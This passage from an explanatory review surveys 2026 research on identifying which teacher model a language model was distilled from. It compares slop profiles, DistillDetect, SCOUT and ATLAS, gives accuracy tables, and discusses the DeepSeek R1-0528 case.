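Modarres and colleagues also compared three larger distilled models with their teachers. A classifier could tell student from teacher 74.6, 77.9 and 99.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. It could tell two sizes of Llama 3.1 apart only 61.4 per cent of the time. They conclude that "shared model lineage does not imply similar fingerprints". A student need not write just like its teacher, but it could still write more like its teacher than like any other model. Identifying the teacher would require testing that, which they did not do.

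The evidence closest to Paech's use of the method comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies, and asked frontier models to name the company behind each text without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right about 98 per cent of the time or more for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight companies, the best model was right 35 per cent of the time.

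All three models made the same kind of mistake, attributing at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. This looks a lot like the shift Paech saw in R1-0528. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. Similarly, the three models attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

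The attributions alone would be poor evidence, because a model that doesn't recognise a writer may name a company it knows. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the attributions of open models' texts to Claude. For example, Opus 5.5 attributed 88 per cent of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but its explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. Its explanations for K3's texts mentioned many more, including dry wit and endings that return to the opening. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts.

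This makes it quite plausible that distillation leaves visible traces in a frontier model's prose. But this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment, because the teachers are known only from accusations and testimony. The traits are also mostly tone, structure and punctuation, which a list of over-used phrases would not capture.

### Changing the profile but not the ancestry

A developer can also remove the phrases that a slop profile depends on. Paech and colleagues fine-tuned Google's gemma-3-12b to avoid its own over-used words and phrases, using lists of three lengths. They measured how much less often the listed patterns appeared, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

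| Version of gemma-3-12b | Listed patterns removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 59.2% | 88.9% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the models' slop with very little loss of ability. When Paech and colleagues clustered slop profiles, one of the fine-tuned models was closer to human authors than any other model they tested. It was still gemma-3-12b with some extra training, so its ancestry had not changed.

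A model may therefore have been distilled from a teacher even if their word habits differ. A developer could train it on the teacher's outputs and then remove the over-used phrases, leaving a profile unlike the teacher's. Developers have commercial reasons to do this even if they aren't hiding anything, because readers dislike slop. Removal works better on some models than others. Paech and colleagues removed only 66.4 per cent of the listed patterns from Llama 3.3 70B, which was more easily damaged by this kind of training.

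The fine-tuned model may have kept Gemma's preferred part-of-speech templates, because the lists contain only words and phrases. Sun and colleagues could still identify models after a paraphrase had changed much of the wording. An investigator who suspected that a developer had removed slop would do better to look at sentence structure than at a tree built from phrases.

Removing slop could also make models look more alike. If two developers train their models to avoid the phrases on the same published list, both models lose those phrases. The toolkit's parsimony method treats a shared absence much like a shared presence, so the two models could move closer together on the tree without sharing a teacher.

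## Tests that use an earlier checkpoint or a calibrated pool of candidates

A resemblance between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how similar they would be if they were unrelated. Some models write so generically that many others resemble them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 was the nearest match even for ChatGPT, which cannot have learned from it. Slop profiles use human writing as their baseline, which can show that a phrase is unusual for people, but not that two models share more phrases than models usually do.

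In 2026 researchers tried to supply the missing baseline in two ways, by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself and by measuring how close the possible teachers are to one another.

### Comparing a student with an earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with a reference checkpoint, usually an earlier model from the same family. Their method, DistillDetect, measures how much better the student predicts a candidate teacher's text than the reference does. For a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, the score is

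f = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

where S is the student, R is the reference, and ℓ is a model's average negative log-likelihood per token. The better a model predicts the answer, the lower its ℓ, so a positive score means that the student predicts it better than the reference.

Suppose a student's ℓ is 0.6 on teacher A's text and 0.9 on teacher B's, while the reference's values are 0.65 and 1.3. The student has improved on the reference by only 0.05 on A's text and by 0.4 on B's, so B is the more likely teacher. Judging by the student's values alone, we would have picked A, because its text is easy to predict.

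To test the method on known teachers, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 answers from a single teacher. They repeated this for three teachers and two sets of maths prompts, and kept the 19 of the 24 students whose maths had improved. They then used the method, with prompts from the set that the student had not seen, to pick each student's teacher from four candidates: the three real teachers and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

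| Method (chance 25%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| N-gram overlap, relative to the reference | 87.5% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Likelihood under the student | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood, relative to the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The 87.5 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of the seven Llama students, so it is best read as approximate.)

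The 100 per cent for n-gram overlap is weak evidence that the method works, because its three scores are close to the 100, 0 and 0 per cent that a method would get by answering "Llama" every time. Adding a reference improved the n-gram method for two of the teachers, but it still did worse than chance on students of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The likelihoods evidently contain information that overlapping phrases miss.

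In a separate run, DistillDetect identified the right teacher for a student model trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

The method also worked on seven public models distilled from the original R1, six of them by DeepSeek. It picked R1 out of ten candidates every time. But when Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, without the chains of thought, its accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious problem when the suspected teacher is a closed model that hides its reasoning.

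The reference must also suit the student. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model (one trained to answer requests) and taught by GPT-OSS, the method was always right with an instruction-tuned reference and always wrong with a base model. An unusual prompt template can also cause errors. When the Llama teacher had written its answers under a specialised maths template, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and it rose only to 75 per cent when the candidates were first given examples of the student's writing.

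### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

Picking the best of four candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them is the teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates. They report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on both prompt sets and both sets point to the same teacher.

By this stricter test they detected 13 of the 19 students, including all twelve students of Qwen and GPT-OSS, which write out their reasoning, but only one of Llama's seven. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates to see whether the method would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did in five of 19 cases when they had set it without any students of that teacher. An investigator of a real model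 doesn't know the teacher in advance, so the second figure is probably more realistic.

### QwQ, the original R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer, and they describe these results as preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has its own dispute with DeepSeek.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has the best reference, its own preview version of November 2024. Compared with that preview, the finished model of March 2025 had moved most clearly towards R1. R1 came out between the two versions, and both prompt sets show the same shift, so this is fairly good evidence that text like R1's went into the later training. It doesn't show that Alibaba collected the text directly from R1, or that R1 was the only teacher.

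OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top for the original R1. This agrees with the first half of Paech's claim, that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. But the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller and earlier model, so the score also reflects everything DeepSeek changed in pre-training and can't rule out AI-written web pages as the source.

GPT-OSS had no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL from 2019 as the reference. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. Both may have learned from OpenAI's o1, so o1 could explain the result equally well. They included the case mainly to show what happens without a proper reference.

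They also looked for o1's influence through its unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic ASCII set, such as "•". They scored o1's answers once as written and once with each of these characters replaced by a code. If a student has learned this pattern from o1, the replacement should make the text harder for it to predict, relative to the reference. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models that were not expected to have learned from it.

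R1's gap was 0.937, more than twelve times that of any student known to have learned from o1. A gap that large probably has other causes too. The gap also depends heavily on the reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.83 compared with GPT-2 XL but 0.32 compared with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. Rawat and colleagues treat the characters as a cue rather than as sufficient evidence on their own.

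### Comparing the candidates with one another

An outside investigator often has no earlier checkpoint and no access to token probabilities. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed SCOUT for this situation in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. The method needs only text from the student and the candidates.

SCOUT starts from part-of-speech patterns, as Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier did. It labels each word and punctuation mark in the first 2,000 characters of an answer and counts runs of three, four and five labels. A candidate's average counts over 200 prompts form its profile. These profiles overlap somewhat with slop, because a repeated phrase is also a repeated pattern. For example, Qwen3-8B's ten most distinctive patterns all come from variants of "let me".

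Next, SCOUT discards the 15 per cent of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, since a pattern that every candidate uses equally often can't help to tell them apart. It then calculates how far the student's answers are from each candidate's profile and calibrates the result:

Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [δ(S, T) − μ(T)] / σ(T)

Here δ(S, T) is the distance between the student's answer to a prompt and candidate T's profile, μ(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to the same prompt from that profile, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances. A low Z means the student is closer to T than the other candidates are. A generic candidate whose profile is close to every model's answers doesn't get a low Z for that reason alone, because its μ is small too.

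The candidate with the lowest Z is the best match, but SCOUT names it only if its lead over the runner-up reaches a threshold set using other models. Otherwise it abstains, meaning the evidence supports none of the candidates.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations. Other groups had trained these models further, ten of them without any new text from R1. In this test, each method had to choose one of ten candidates. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method assigned to R1.

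| Method | Maths (OMI) | Maths (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SCOUT without calibration | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

SCOUT also assigned both distilled parents to R1, but neither of the pre-distillation base models. On the conversation prompts, the same profiles were almost useless until Jang and colleagues calibrated them. This is the clearest evidence that raw resemblance must be compared with a baseline. If the student had already learned from the teacher by the reference checkpoint, subtracting the reference removes most of the evidence, as the last row shows.

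The twelve models behind the perfect score descend from just two parents with the same teacher, so they are not twelve independent tests. The score also depends on how many patterns SCOUT discards. On the OASST1 prompts, it assigned all twelve models to R1 when it discarded 10 or 15 per cent of patterns, but only one model when it discarded none or 25 per cent. Jang and colleagues used 15 per cent throughout, but an investigator with different candidates could not be sure that 15 per cent would still work well.

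Jang and colleagues tested abstention on students they trained themselves. SCOUT detected 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the pool, SCOUT accepted none of the remaining candidates. They also adapted Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier so that it could abstain, but it wrongly accepted a candidate for 11 of the 19 maths students.

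### Close relatives and later training

SCOUT is much less accurate when the pool contains several relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues tested it on seven models distilled from R1, and it assigned all seven to R1 when the pool had ten candidates. When they added the other six R1-trained models to each model's pool, SCOUT chose R1 only once. DistillDetect, which had a reference from before distillation, still got six right. Calibration can correct for a candidate that is close to every student, but not for one that is especially close to the student being tested. An investigator who suspects that the text came through an intermediary therefore needs more than current outputs.

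Some kinds of further training can also hide a teacher. SCOUT's evidence for the teacher survived reinforcement learning and preference training in thirteen series of public checkpoints. But the evidence soon pointed to a new teacher when Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 students again on 800 of that teacher's answers. They did this separately with each of two new teachers, for a total of 36 runs. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 runs after 5 per cent of the training, or about 40 answers, and in all 36 after a quarter of it.

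In another experiment, they checked whether the earlier teacher was still detectable. Even with the new teacher removed from the pool, SCOUT found the old one in only 6 of 18 cases by the end, no better than guessing among the three remaining candidates. So abstention doesn't clear a company of distillation, and a fairly small amount of new text can change which teacher a model resembles. The second finding makes the kind of switch Paech proposed more plausible. These students had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, though, and the amount of text needed for a model of DeepSeek's size could be very different.

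A provider can plant watermarks in its model's outputs. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detected such watermarks in distilled students. They are a different kind of evidence because they depend on a secret key rather than on the teacher's habits.

### Which family a current model resembles

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, included Gemini among the possible teachers. Their method, ATLAS, starts with an ordinary language model and trains a small add-on for each of three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict that family's writing. It scores a text by how much each add-on improves the model's prediction of it, and standardises the scores using texts by Mistral and Llama models. If no add-on improves the prediction, ATLAS counts the text as a poor fit for all three families.

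Ko and colleagues first tested ATLAS on six small public models whose makers had named the teacher, and then on models from companies that had not reported one. When a model wrote out its reasoning, they scored only the final answer.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | No family fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, taught by GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, taught by GPT | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
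| Qwen3.5-27B, taught by Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, taught by Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, taught by Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
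| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

All six students matched their known teachers, so final answers can contain enough evidence to identify a teacher, even though DistillDetect failed without the reasoning. The two matches with Gemini were the weakest.

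Falcon3 and Granite are included for comparison because neither has any reported distillation from the three families. ATLAS found no good fit for most Falcon3 and Granite texts, but found one for nearly every text from the large commercial models. Those companies could all have trained on the three families' outputs, directly or indirectly, or recent assistants could have come to write alike for other reasons.

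The figures for Kimi-K2.6 show how much the candidate pool matters. ATLAS attributed 85.2 per cent of K2.6's texts to Claude, whereas Claude Fable 5.2, which had no list of candidates in Desai and colleagues' study, usually recognised K2.6 as Moonshot's. Moonshot was not one of ATLAS's options, so ATLAS had to attribute a style that was mostly Moonshot's own to another company.

ATLAS also tends to misattribute text to Claude when the text comes from models newer than those in its training data. In a test with five families, Ko and colleagues found that it attributed 32.5 per cent of newer Gemini models' texts and 13.7 per cent of newer GPT models' texts to Claude. This error may account for some of the apparent resemblance to Claude. It can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks so much like GPT, a result that fits OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was still collecting OpenAI's outputs in 2026.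 But the split result for V3.2 shows that DeepSeek's models don't all resemble the same vendor's models, so V4-Pro is a poor guide to what R1-0528 learned from.

### The slop tree and R1-0528

Paech's tree can't abstain, because it must attach R1-0528 somewhere. It also doesn't correct for candidates that resemble every model, or use a threshold tested on students with known teachers. It includes the original R1 as an informal reference, but it doesn't separate a move towards Gemini from a move away from OpenAI.

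None of the three studies tested R1-0528 against Gemini. Rawat and colleagues examined the original R1, and their candidates included Google's open Gemma model but not Gemini. Jang and colleagues used R1 as a teacher and had no Gemini model in their pools. Ko and colleagues included Gemini as a candidate, but the only DeepSeek models they tested were V3.2 and V4-Pro.

Such a test looks feasible because DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and R1-0528, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate how well each predicts a given text. DistillDetect would use the original R1 as the reference and would need answers from the Gemini models of spring 2025, preferably with their reasoning traces, and comparable text from OpenAI and other vendors. If the update mainly made R1 less like OpenAI's models, R1-0528 should predict Gemini's text little better than the original R1 does.
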